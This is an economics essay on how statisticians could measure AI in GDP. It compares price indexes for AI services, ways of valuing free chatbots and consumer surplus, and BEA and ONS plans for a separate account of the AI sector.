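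I think statisticians should keep using cost to measure the dollar value, ask firms directly what they spend on coding agents, and put most of their effort into the price index. They should be suspicious of the recorded figures for in-house software investment if those are flat or falling while providers' sales of coding agents are rising.

Coyle and Poquiz point out that the value of training data changes as the models trained on it improve, so the value of the input depends on the value of the output. They count this circularity among the drawbacks of the sum-of-costs method, but I think it is a bigger problem for the expected-earnings method. If a publisher spends $10 million digitising an archive, the sum of costs starts from $10 million however well the resulting model sells. This ignores the archive's new value, but it isn't circular. To value the archive by its expected earnings, statisticians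 would need to know how much of the model's income is due to the archive. They couldn't work that out by first valuing the model separately, because doing so requires subtracting the archive's share.

Coyle and Poquiz suggest experiments that vary the training data and measure how the model's performance changes. These could show which datasets matter most, although someone would still have to put a dollar value on the performance. They also suggest data exchanges, which countries from China to the UK are trying out. A company's customer emails would be much harder to price than the data in existing markets, such as financial data, which trades in standardised units.

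### What happened with software and research

Statisticians have added intangible assets to the accounts before. van de Ven (2022) lists software among the assets that the 1993 SNA introduced, and Santiago Calderón dates its addition to the American accounts to 1998. R&D became an asset in the 2008 SNA and entered American GDP in 2013. Each change took about five years to get from the international manual to the American accounts. Data should take three years if BEA keeps to its plan.

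The R&D change raised the measured level of American GDP for 2012 by about 2.5 percent, roughly as much as the change for data would, although nobody had produced anything more. BEA also revised earlier years, which is essential because the change would otherwise look like a sudden boom.

Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel wanted to go much further, arguing that any spending that gives up consumption now for more consumption later is investment, including spending on brands, staff training and the way a firm is organised. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), they estimated that American statistics still left out as much as $800 billion of intangible investment in 2003, and more than $3 trillion of capital. Including it raised the measured growth of output per worker and attributed more of it to capital and less to productivity.

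The 2025 SNA moves partway towards their position by counting marketing assets, such as brands, as produced assets, but it still treats training and reorganisation as current costs. When the bank redesigns its loan department around agents and retrains the staff, the accounts record no investment in the new organisation, even if it pays off for a decade. This can delay measured productivity gains. Firms can also move intangible assets to subsidiaries abroad, which makes the assets harder to assign to a country.

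The case for counting reorganisation as investment is strong in principle, and probably stronger now that so many firms are rearranging work around AI. But there are no invoices from which to measure its value, so Corrado, Hulten and Sichel had to assume that managers spend a fifth of their time building up the organisation. Assuming two fifths would double the estimate for that part of investment.

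## Building a price index for AI services

As the bank's loan system showed, the accuracy of a volume figure depends on the price index used to calculate it. This also applies to the fees that deployers pay for agents. To build a deflator for these fees, statisticians have to decide what counts as the same service when providers replace their models every few months.

### Matched models and hedonic regression

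A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. In the invented market below, two new models replace two old ones. The score measures ability, and prices are per million tokens.

| | Score | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old small model | 40 | $2 | $2 | withdrawn |
| Old large model | 60 | $8 | $8 | withdrawn |
| New small model | 60 | not yet on sale | $4 | $4 |
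| New large model | 80 | not yet on sale | $16 | $16 |

A matched-model index stays flat because no model changes its price, but a customer who needs a score of 60 paid $8 in May and can pay $4 in July.

A hedonic index catches this by estimating how price depends on quality. The usual regression is:

Log of price = constant + β × quality + month effect

Here β is the premium for a better model, and the month effect is the price change at constant quality. In the example, 20 extra points multiply the price by four in both May and July. The geometric mean price doubles from $4 to $8, but the average score also rises by 20 points, which alone would quadruple the price. The price at constant quality therefore halves (2 ÷ 4 = 0.5).

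In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied both methods to list prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026. The quality measure combines 4,605 scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The matched-model index fell 7 percent a year, and the hedonic index fell about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). As in the example, the average list price rose slightly, so the fall in the hedonic index came entirely from better models. Half of that fall occurred in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

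A matched-model index works poorly for AI services because the biggest providers rarely change a model's price after setting it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. New versions often entered at their predecessor's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers get the improvement by switching models, and a matched-model index doesn't capture the switch.

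Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that hedonic regression needs a stable list of product characteristics, whereas AI often improves in jumps. They instead divide each model's price by a capability score. Their list-price index for leading models falls 24.5 percent a year and their adjusted index 38.5 percent. The adjusted figure is close to Zhu's but hard to reproduce. The draft's growth rates for the score imply a rise from roughly 119 to 156 over the three years, which would turn a March 2026 price of $21 into about $16 in constant-capability terms, but the draft reports about $8. Dividing by the score is also questionable because the scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 25 percent more capable than one that scores 120.

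### The cheapest model in each tier

Korinek and McKelvey match tiers of ability instead of individual models. They use the data from Demirer and colleagues to find the lowest price per million prompt tokens (the text a customer sends) within each benchmark tier, then compare it with that tier's lowest price the month before. A new tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so an expensive new top tier doesn't push the index up.

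Korinek and McKelvey combine the tiers with a Fisher index, the geometric mean of two simpler indexes. Suppose the cheapest basic model falls from $1 to $0.50 per unit of tokens, and the cheapest advanced model from $10 to $9. Customers buy 100 basic units and 10 advanced units in the first month, then 200 and 10 in the second. The first month's quantities cost $200 at the old prices and $140 at the new ones, for an index of 0.70. The second month's quantities cost $300 at the old prices and $190 at the new ones, for an index of 0.633. The Fisher index is √(0.70 × 0.633), or about 0.67. Chaining means multiplying the monthly indexes together, so if the next month's index is 0.90, the price level after two months is 0.67 × 0.90, or about 0.60.

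On the real data, the price per token falls by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models also write longer answers. Their responses to benchmark questions lengthen about 2.2 times a year, so the customer needs more tokens to get the same thing:

Price per token after one year = 1 ÷ 35 = 0.0286

Price per answer after one year = 0.0286 × 2.2 = 0.063

This is a fall of about 94 percent, or 16-fold. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI compute rose from $90.5 billion in 2024 to $219.2 billion in 2025, an increase of 142 percent. They assume that inference accounts for half of it in both years, so spending on inference grew at the same rate:

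Volume index = value index ÷ price index = 2.42 ÷ 0.063 = 38.5

Spending rose less than 2.5-fold while estimated volume rose about 39-fold, and nearly all of the difference comes from the deflator.

This calculation measures spending by what the compute would cost to rent but deflates it by what customers pay for tokens, so it is accurate only if providers' margins stay the same. If providers cut their mark-up over compute costs from 50 percent to 10 percent, prices would fall without any extra output per chip, and the correct figure would be 38.5 × 1.10 ÷ 1.50, or about 28-fold. That correction would be large in most industries, but here it is minor compared with the effect of choosing a different price index.

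### A separate deflator for training

Training has no price per token, because providers mostly train models for themselves. Korinek and McKelvey instead use an estimate of algorithmic progress, in which the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds a year, so each unit of compute does nearly three times as much. The physical quantity of compute grew 214 percent in 2025, to 3.14 times its earlier level. Multiplying this by about 2.8 for algorithmic progress gives an 8.9-fold rise in the volume of training. Spending grew 142 percent, which implies that the price fell by about 73 percent.

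The result also depends on the formula for combining the two volumes. Weighting inference and training equally, as Korinek and McKelvey do, gives a 24-fold rise in total AI production, while a Fisher index of the same two figures would give a rise of about 18.5-fold. Statisticians can ignore such differences when everything grows by a few percent a year, but not at these growth rates.

### Do benchmark tiers track usefulness?

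A tier index treats two models with the same score as the same product, but buyers don't. Demirer and colleagues found that prices differed by up to a factor of 100 among models with similar scores. Open models, whose developers publish them for any company to run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured ability, yet closed models had most of the market throughout 2025. (The paper's introduction puts the open models' share below 30 percent of tokens throughout, but a later section puts it at 45 percent in August.) Either the scores don't measure something that customers pay for, or customers care about privacy, support and reputation. In both cases a cheap open model is an imperfect substitute, and an index that treats it as a perfect one exaggerates the fall in prices.

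Benchmark tests also differ from jobs. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that a model with a strong benchmark result may not be able to complete tasks at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page listing the research group's findings, describes a November 2026 trial of six models on the group's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

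Models may have seen some test questions during training. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but changed the distances between them. Under one treatment of measurement error, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 59 percent to 32 percent. A ranking is enough for a customer who wants the best model, but a price index depends on how much better that model is, so statisticians who check only that their scale ranks models sensibly would miss this problem.

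The choice of tier also affects the measured price decline. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

### The cheapest model and the usual purchase

Most customers don't buy the cheapest model in a tier, and many spend their savings on a better one. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price of prompt tokens stayed near $1 per million through 2025. During the same year, the median score of the models people used, weighted by tokens, rose from about 30 to 44.

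These figures give a rough estimate of the price fall for the usual purchase. Each extra point on the score goes with a price about 3.9 percent higher, so 14 points would normally add 71 percent. Getting them at no extra charge is equivalent to a price fall of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.71, or about 41 percent. The paper's other estimated premiums give falls of between 33 and 51 percent, still far below 94 percent. However, Demirer and colleagues warn that a one-point gain may not mean the same thing at different levels of the scale.

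Some evidence points in the other direction. Zhu had usage data for 56 models in 2025, and the hedonic index for that group fell by 86 percent when every model counted equally and by 95 percent when models were weighted by their share of tokens. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it means that statisticians can't assume proper weights would slow the decline.

The table applies several published indexes to the same 142 percent growth in spending. The indexes cover different periods, so the table only compares methods. The last row comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score, including the tokens used along the way.

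| Index | Annual price fall | Implied rise in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model list prices (Zhu) | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| Hedonic list prices (Zhu) | 40% | 4-fold |
| Cheapest model per tier, adjusted for length (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 39-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 92% | 31-fold |

An index of the cheapest option is good for tracking technology because it shows what a careful buyer could achieve. But a deflator has to match the revenue it deflates, which comes mostly from customers who bought other options. The hedonic figure is therefore a better starting point for a deflator, though its wide interval makes it a poor basis for a single official number.

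### Tokens, tasks and wages

Agents make the unit of output harder to choose. An agent may read the same files repeatedly, try several approaches and check its work, and it charges for tokens throughout. The price that matters to the deployer is:

Cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a provider sells agents that prepare tax returns. In the second year, it cuts the token price, but its agents work much longer on each return.

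| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 0.5 million | 3 million |
| Cost per attempt | $5 | $12 |
| Attempts that pass review | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per accepted return | $10 | $15 |
| Cost of the same return from a clerk | $60 | $60 |

The price per token falls by 60 percent, but the cost per accepted return rises by 50 percent. For a firm that used clerks in the first year and agents in the second, the cost per return falls from $60 to $15, or by 75 percent.

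If the provider's revenue grows from $10,000 to $60,000, deflating it by the token index gives a 15-fold increase in volume (6 ÷ 0.4). Deflating it by the task index gives a 4-fold increase (6 ÷ 1.5), which matches the rise in accepted returns from 1,000 to 4,000. The task index is right if the returns are equally good. If the longer process also finds deductions that the old agents missed, the product has improved and the true price rise is smaller than 50 percent. The general adjustment for longer answers wouldn't have corrected the token index, because it multiplies the index by only 2.2 and these agents' token use grew sixfold. The adjusted index would be 0.88, which is still a 12 percent fall in price.

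The wage comparison shows how much the switching firm saves on tax returns, so it helps to explain changes in the price of tax preparation. It would be wrong to deflate the provider's revenue with it, because the provider never sold a return for $60. However, if the customer used to buy the work from an outside bookkeeping firm, the agent and the bookkeeper sell competing versions of one service, and there is a good case for recording the switch as a price cut. Korinek and McKelvey expect comparisons with wages to become more relevant as AI replaces more labour.

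Review costs can change the result again. If a clerk's time checking each attempt costs $10, an accepted return costs ($5 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $30 in the first year and ($12 + $10) ÷ 0.8 = $27.50 in the second. The deployer is slightly better off even though the provider's service has become more expensive. The cost of checking doesn't belong in the price of the agent because it is the deployer's own labour.

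Good data on completed tasks barely exist. Zhu tried to build a task index, but every estimate was compatible with either a rise or a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. A statistical agency could fix this by running the same set of tasks every month and recording the tokens used. It should also collect actual bills, because list prices can overstate what agents cost to run. Providers give deep discounts when an agent sends text that the system has already processed.

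### Prices in 2026

The central estimate of Zhu's hedonic index is a rise of about 5 percent between January and July 2026, with an interval that includes both a fall and a larger rise. The cheapest options still became much cheaper. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to score 75 percent on a difficult science test. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004. Both findings can be true because the index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Tabarrok's example tracks the cheapest way to reach an old standard.

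Meanwhile, hardware became more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports rising prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, and Korinek and McKelvey mention rising prices for compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Higher chip prices don't necessarily raise token prices, however. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could serve more agents.

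Extrapolating the old trend through 2026 would therefore be risky. A deflator that falls 94 percent a year falls by about 80 percent in seven months. If spending had stayed flat, the accounts would have shown volume rising fivefold during months when Zhu's index did not fall. Korinek and McKelvey's spending estimates would also need adjusting, since they hold the rental price of each type of chip constant.

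Statisticians should also watch for changes in their sources. The first version of Zhu's paper also covered August 2026 and reported a much faster price decline. But the August prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier ones came from archived copies. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu dropped August from the main results. When most continuing prices are flat, a sudden fall in an AI price index can mean that better models have arrived, or only that someone has changed the list of models.

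### What official indexes do now

Official statistics have no established deflator for AI agents. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prices software in its consumer price index with the matched-model method and no hedonic adjustment. In 2023, two BLS economists tested hedonic models for the producer price index of cloud services, using processor characteristics or a cloud company's own performance ratings. They presented this as a method the bureau might adopt. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's software deflator, as Bontadini and colleagues describe it, combines input costs with matched-model prices and probably understates improvements even in ordinary software.

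Brookings, an American think tank, points out that generic software deflators can miss gains when a company adds AI to an existing product at the same price. A price index can also count an added AI feature as inflation. If the office suite in the earlier example goes from $20 to $25 because it now includes an assistant, an index that treats it as the same product records a 25 percent price rise. Carollo and colleagues report that American software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because of added AI features, and that AI-related price increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

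Bontadini and colleagues suggest a different method for each type of product. For an office suite, statisticians could compare the prices of versions with and without AI. This would isolate the premium for AI but miss improvements in the assistant. For agents, they propose a price per completed task, adjusted for capability. Some companies already charge this way. Salesforce, for example, has a fixed price per conversation for its Agentforce agents. International guidance on cloud computing recommends tracking the bill of a representative heavy user, which would at least capture discounts.

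Coyle and Poquiz also point out that an AI service can improve through use and fine-tuning while its name and price stay the same. Even a perfectly matched model may therefore be a different product by the end of the year. Running the same tasks every month would also detect this change.

### Lessons from chips and mobile phones

Price indexes for computer chips had the same problem. Zhu cites work by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who measured the quality of microprocessors by their benchmark performance. The official producer price index compared the prices of the same chips over time. Once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale, the index began to understate the fall in prices, because it missed the better value that new chips offered. AI providers now price their services in a very similar way.

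Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's estimate that the American consumer price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because BLS was slow to include mobile service, which was then a new product. Over ten years, an error of that size would leave the price level about 25 percent too high and the measured volume of telephone service about 20 percent too low.

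For AI services, the gap between Zhu's two indexes would leave the price level about 55 percent too high after one year. A ten-year delay in including mobile phones caused a smaller error, so an agency that waits for its next major revision to add new AI models could exceed that error before the revision takes place.

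## Counting AI output that nobody pays for

A deflator turns spending into volume, so it doesn't work when nobody spends anything. Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one payer for every twelve users (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The subscriber count includes business plans. In February, OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, according to Search Engine Land, which works out to about 5.6 percent of users paying. Coyle and Poquiz had put the share at about 3 percent in early 2025.

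### Free chatbots and downloadable models

When a household uses a free chatbot, the national accounts record no consumption. Suppose the provider spends $100 on electricity and rented chips for its free users and covers the loss with investors' money. Its output from those users is zero, so its value added is −$100. Its suppliers' value added is $100, so the free service adds nothing to GDP. If advertisers cover the cost instead, their $100 is an intermediate input and enters GDP only through the price of what they sell.

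Less output goes uncounted when an employee uses the free chatbot at work, because GDP already includes the firm's product. But Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians then find it harder to trace how much other industries depend on the technology sector.

Open models are free to download, but running them costs money. Suppose the tax-preparation firm stops paying $60,000 for agents and instead spends $20,000 on electricity and rented servers to run an open model. The firm's value added rises from $640,000 to $680,000, its AI suppliers' value added falls from $60,000 to $20,000, and GDP from the activity stays at $1,000,000. The accounts record the firm's higher profit but don't attribute it to the model. If a household runs the same model at home, GDP includes the computer and the electricity but not the work the model does.

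### A household replaces its adviser

A household with $50,000 to spend pays a financial adviser $300 a year. If it switches to an agent that costs $20 and gives equally good advice, its spending on advice falls by 93 percent. If the household saves the other $280, its total consumption falls to $49,720. If it spends the $280 on other things, the total stays at $50,000. The household is no worse off in either case, since it has the same advice and an extra $280.

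In the table, the household spends the $280 elsewhere. Volumes are in the prices of the year before the switch.

| | Adviser | Agent, counted as a different service | Agent, counted as the same service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on advice | $300 | $20 | $20 |
| Other spending | $49,700 | $49,980 | $49,980 |
| Volume of advice | $300 | $20 | $300 |
| Total volume of consumption | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,280 |

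The last column treats the switch as a price cut from $300 to $20, so the volume of advice doesn't change. This works only because the agent has a price. If the agent were free, its recorded value would be zero, so its measured volume would be zero under any price index. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* warns that GDP can even move in the wrong direction when free goods replace paid services.

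GDP does not include the work a family does on its own tax return. Some countries estimate such unpaid work in a satellite account for households, usually by multiplying the hours by a market wage. Ten hours at $25 an hour would count as $250 of household production. If an agent cut the family's time to one hour, measured production would fall to $25, although the family would still file the same return.

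Brookings suggests adding questions about time saved with AI to the American Time Use Survey, and treating AI devices at home as household capital that provides services. The capital approach suits a robot that the family owns better than an agent that it rents by the month. If a rented agent prepares the family's tax return, statisticians would need to value the finished return, for example at what a tax preparer charges, and subtract the agent's fee.

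### Public services

Suppose a benefits office decides 20,000 claims a year at a cost of $1,000,000, and agents reduce that cost to $400,000. Unlike the tax-preparation firm, the office has no sales, so its savings can't become operating surplus. Statisticians value its output at cost, so the recorded value falls by $600,000, and GDP falls with it unless the government spends the money on something else.

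The volume figure depends on the method. If statisticians deflate the office's costs by an index of wages and other input prices, and those prices haven't changed, volume falls by 60 percent. If they count claims, volume stays the same. Counting claims is better, though it would still miss faster or more accurate decisions. Coyle and Poquiz argue that the benefits of AI in public services come from greater effectiveness rather than more services, so statisticians need to measure outcomes too. If the recorded volume of a public service falls while its caseload doesn't, the figure may still come from costs, and statisticians should check that first.

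### Output-saving technical change

Economists usually think of technical progress as getting more output from the same labour and capital. Hulten and Nakamura (2021), in *Expanded GDP for Welfare Measurement in the 21st Century*, add a kind of progress that gives people more benefit from the same output. They call it output-saving because people can also keep their old standard of living with less output. Their example is a free app that steers drivers around traffic jams. Drivers arrive sooner and burn less petrol, which GDP records as a decline in output.

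The idea rests on a "consumption technology", which turns the goods people buy into the things they want, such as arriving on time. When it improves, welfare can rise faster than GDP. In the simplest version of the model:

Expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP

θ = V ÷ GDP

Here θ is the rate of output-saving change and V is what people would pay for the improvement. For the household with the agent, V is $280 and consumption is $50,000, so θ is 0.56 percent and expanded consumption is $50,280. The last column of the table has the same total because it also values the advice at $300. So statisticians who have already corrected the deflator shouldn't also add V.

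Hulten and Nakamura also warn against simply adding estimates of V to a year's GDP. V is the gap in welfare between two dates, which may be many years apart. Separate estimates for several products also don't generally add up to the value of having them all. If two chatbots are equally good, a user might accept almost nothing to give up either one but demand a lot to give up both.

### Cost, the paid price or a survey

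Coyle and Poquiz list three proposals for including free digital services in household consumption.

Statisticians could value the free service at what it costs to provide. In the investor-funded case above, they would add $100 to the provider's output and to household consumption, as if the provider had made a gift to its users. GDP from the free service would be $100. If paying subscribers cover the cost, their fees are already in consumption, and adding the $100 would count the same costs twice. As with the bank's loan system, the recorded value would fall whenever the service became cheaper to produce, so statisticians would need a good deflator.

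Using the price of the paid version is simpler but produces a figure that is far too high. At a hypothetical $20 a month, ChatGPT's 1.1 billion non-paying users would add $264 billion a year to world consumption. These users have chosen not to pay, and the free version usually does less. In the American survey described below, the median user would have given up every AI tool for a month in return for about $11.

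The remaining option is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up the service, an amount economists call willingness to accept. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that someone who gives up a paid service also saves the fee, so the answer measures only the benefit beyond the price, which is called consumer surplus.

### How GDP-B works

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) used such answers to build a version of GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. Their main example is Facebook. In 2016 and 2017, they offered each of 2,885 American users a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. To encourage honest answers, they acted on the choices of one in every 200 participants and checked remotely that anyone they paid stayed off Facebook. They estimated from the acceptance rates that the median user wanted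 $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month, or about $506 for a year.

The simpler of their two methods adds this value to GDP:

Total income = GDP + (yearly value per user × number of users)

For 2017, total income was $19.39 trillion + ($506 × 202 million) = $19.49 trillion. Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so total income that year was just GDP. From 2003 to 2017, total income grew 29.50 percent after inflation, compared with 28.82 percent for GDP. The difference in growth is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

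The other method also counts the gain from Facebook's arrival. It imagines that people could have bought the 2017 version in 2003, at a price just high enough that nobody did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put this "reservation price" at $2,152 a year, or about $2,798 in 2017 dollars. The gain is the area of a triangle under the demand curve:

½ × ($2,798 − $506) × 202 million = about $231 billion

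This method adds 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. However, the reservation price comes from a regression that leaves out the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including them raises the reservation price to $8,126 and the gain to more than $1 trillion. An estimate that more than quadruples because of two of the twelve offers is too unstable for official statistics. The total-income method doesn't need a reservation price, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

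Even with that method, the median participant in a Dutch university laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month but only €0.18 to give up Skype. If 10 million people valued WhatsApp that highly, it alone would have added 4.1 percentage points a year to Dutch growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer the figure only as a rough indication, since the sample wasn't representative. The €536 also reflects the loss of contact with friends who would all still be on WhatsApp. This should matter less for a chatbot, which works just as well if nobody else uses it.

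### What Americans say AI is worth

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
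| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The surplus is the mean value multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. Nguyen reports a July 2026 update, based on 2,000 people, that puts the surplus at $183 billion. Between March and July, the value per user fell slightly, and the surplus grew because of new users.

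Almost half of the $172 billion comes from the roughly 12 percent of respondents who refused even $500. The calculation values each of them at exactly that amount, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean (0.12 × $500). Their true valuations, which the survey couldn't measure, could be much higher, so the total may be too low. Using the median, as the Facebook calculation did, would give about $16 billion ($11.48 × 115.3 million × 12), but the mean is the right choice for a total.

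Unlike the Facebook users, these respondents knew that nobody would pay them or take their chatbot away. Nearly half also used AI for work. A freelance translator might value a chatbot because it brings in more income. GDP already includes that income, so adding the translator's whole valuation would count some of it twice.

The growth since 2024 is uncertain too. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024. According to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), they multiplied $98 a month by 82 million users. But $98 is also the mean valuation from July 2025, so the estimate seems to combine 2024 users with a 2025 valuation. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median valuation was $0.52.

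### Production and welfare

Many national accountants would reply that none of this surplus belongs in GDP. National accounts "measure production, not welfare", as Coyle and Poquiz put it. GDP also leaves out the consumer surplus from paid goods, such as the $3 gained by somebody who would pay $5 for a $2 coffee. Adding the surplus from AI but not from coffee or tap water would exaggerate AI's share of the economy.

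Adding it for everything would mean that measured output no longer matched income. Nobody earns the $172 billion, so including it in GDP would lead a finance ministry to overestimate how much it could collect from taxes on income.

Recording free services at cost stays within the production boundary, because the provider uses chips and electricity to supply them. Valuing them at a market price also stays within it, and statisticians already value owner-occupied homes by the rents of similar ones, but it is hard to find a paid chatbot similar enough to the free one. Counting claims in a benefits office and treating the household's agent as a cheaper adviser also fit the existing rules, since they only change how statisticians measure volume. GDP-B and expanded GDP deliberately go beyond the boundary and should appear alongside GDP, as should estimates of unpaid household work.

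Cost is therefore the best basis for valuing free chatbots if statisticians want to include them in GDP. Providers would then need to report how much compute goes to free users and who pays for it. Korinek and McKelvey's compute-based estimates include free use but don't separate it from paid use.

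## Compiling a separate account of the AI sector

Agents' fees, training costs and in-house software appear in different parts of the national accounts, mixed with spending unrelated to AI. To get one figure for the sector, statisticians compile a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that gathers data on a single theme from across industries and leaves GDP unchanged. The UK calls it a thematic account. BEA has produced satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. According to Highfill and colleagues, the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 percent.

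Adding up such shares would be a mistake, because the accounts can overlap. AI software, for example, would belong to both an AI account and the digital economy account.

### BEA's three steps

BEA first chooses the relevant products from the supply and use tables, then estimates what share of each belongs to the theme. Finally, it uses the tables to work out which industries produced that share, how much value they added, and how many people they employed and at what pay.

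Choosing the products requires a definition of AI, and American agencies don't share one. The Census Bureau's definition lists data analytics among the types of AI. The OECD's covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A program that charts last month's sales could arguably count as AI under the Census Bureau's definition, but not under the OECD's. The US patent office also counts AI hardware, such as specialised chips. Highfill and colleagues don't settle on a definition, but they suggest starting with four areas that most definitions have in common: chips, software, computer and data services, and R&D.

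The second step is the hardest, since no product category in the American tables contains only AI. Research has the best data, because the National Science Foundation's surveys have identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019. For chips, the International Trade Administration publishes trade figures for dozens of types of semiconductor, but Highfill and colleagues conclude that these can't directly measure the production of AI chips. BEA prefers government data because they are more representative and more companies respond, but for new technologies it sometimes has to use private data, such as the cloud-computing prices it took from the research firm 451 Research.

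The third step is mostly arithmetic. In this invented economy, statisticians have already estimated the AI shares:

| Product | Total output | AI share | AI output | Value added as a share of output | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $100 billion | 40% | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
| Software | $500 billion | 10% | $50 billion | 70% | $35 billion |
| Computer and data services | $400 billion | 15% | $60 billion | 60% | $36 billion |
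| R&D | $300 billion | 10% | $30 billion | 60% | $18 billion |
| Total | $1,300 billion | | $180 billion | | $109 billion |

The AI share of computer and data services is uncertain. If it were 25 percent instead of the assumed 15 percent, AI value added would be $133 billion, or 22 percent more, a larger change than most sectors' growth over several years.

The ratios in the value-added column describe whole industries, because the tables don't show AI producers separately. A provider that spends most of its revenue on rented compute adds much less value per dollar of sales than an ordinary software publisher. Applying the software industry's 70 percent to that provider would make the account too large even if every AI share were correct. The error grows as AI providers grow, and Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models already produce a noticeable fraction of the software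 industry's output.

This kind of account measures the production of AI but leaves out most of what deployers gain from it. The tax-preparation firm that replaced eight clerks would appear only as a customer, so the account would include the $60,000 fee it pays but not its extra $260,000 of surplus.

### What BEA and the ONS have published

Arora (2026) announced on 15 June 2026 that BEA would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy that year. They will cover data-centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. This scope is wider than the four areas in the 2025 paper. The difference could be large during a building boom, because construction work on a data centre would count towards the AI economy before the centre produced any tokens.

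BEA does not seem to have published the figures by early December 2026. Its description of new projects, updated after 29 September, still listed them as planned for 2026. They are now meant to measure the "SI economy", because President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists only research papers, a presentation and Arora's announcement as its AI work up to July 2026. So there is no official American total to compare with the estimates below.

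The UK is at an earlier stage. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) paper *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised on 21 September 2026, sets out an approach for an account that the ONS has yet to develop. The ONS has picked several product categories as relevant to AI and explained why it chose each. It has not yet resolved how to deal with data gaps or the questions of where AI production takes place and who owns the assets.

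The ONS's plans are broader than BEA's in one respect. A companion article from August describes the ONS account as a possible framework for tracking AI investment and use as well as production, and for assessing the role of data centres. A table of use could show which industries buy agents. BEA's supply and use tables could show this too if its statisticians can isolate the AI share of each industry's purchases, but so far BEA has announced only a measure of production.

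In the meantime, the UK has a count based on companies. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found more than 5,800 AI companies, with revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion. The number of companies had risen 85 percent in two years. A list like this is much quicker to compile than a thematic account, but it leaves out, for example, the software that a bank's own staff and agents write, unless the bank is on the list. The count can also rise because researchers have become better at finding companies. Its totals are therefore unlikely to match those in the ONS account.

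### An island of AI

Korinek and McKelvey avoid the problem of AI shares by starting from the chips. They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island, and that people, power stations and chip factories are all somewhere else. The island sells AI services to the human economy and invests in its own models. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

AI GDP = training compute + AI services − electricity − labour

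Training counts as investment because it adds to the island's stock of models. The island also buys chips and data centres, but these purchases count as both investment and imports, so they cancel out. AI services that the laboratories use in their own research are not exported.

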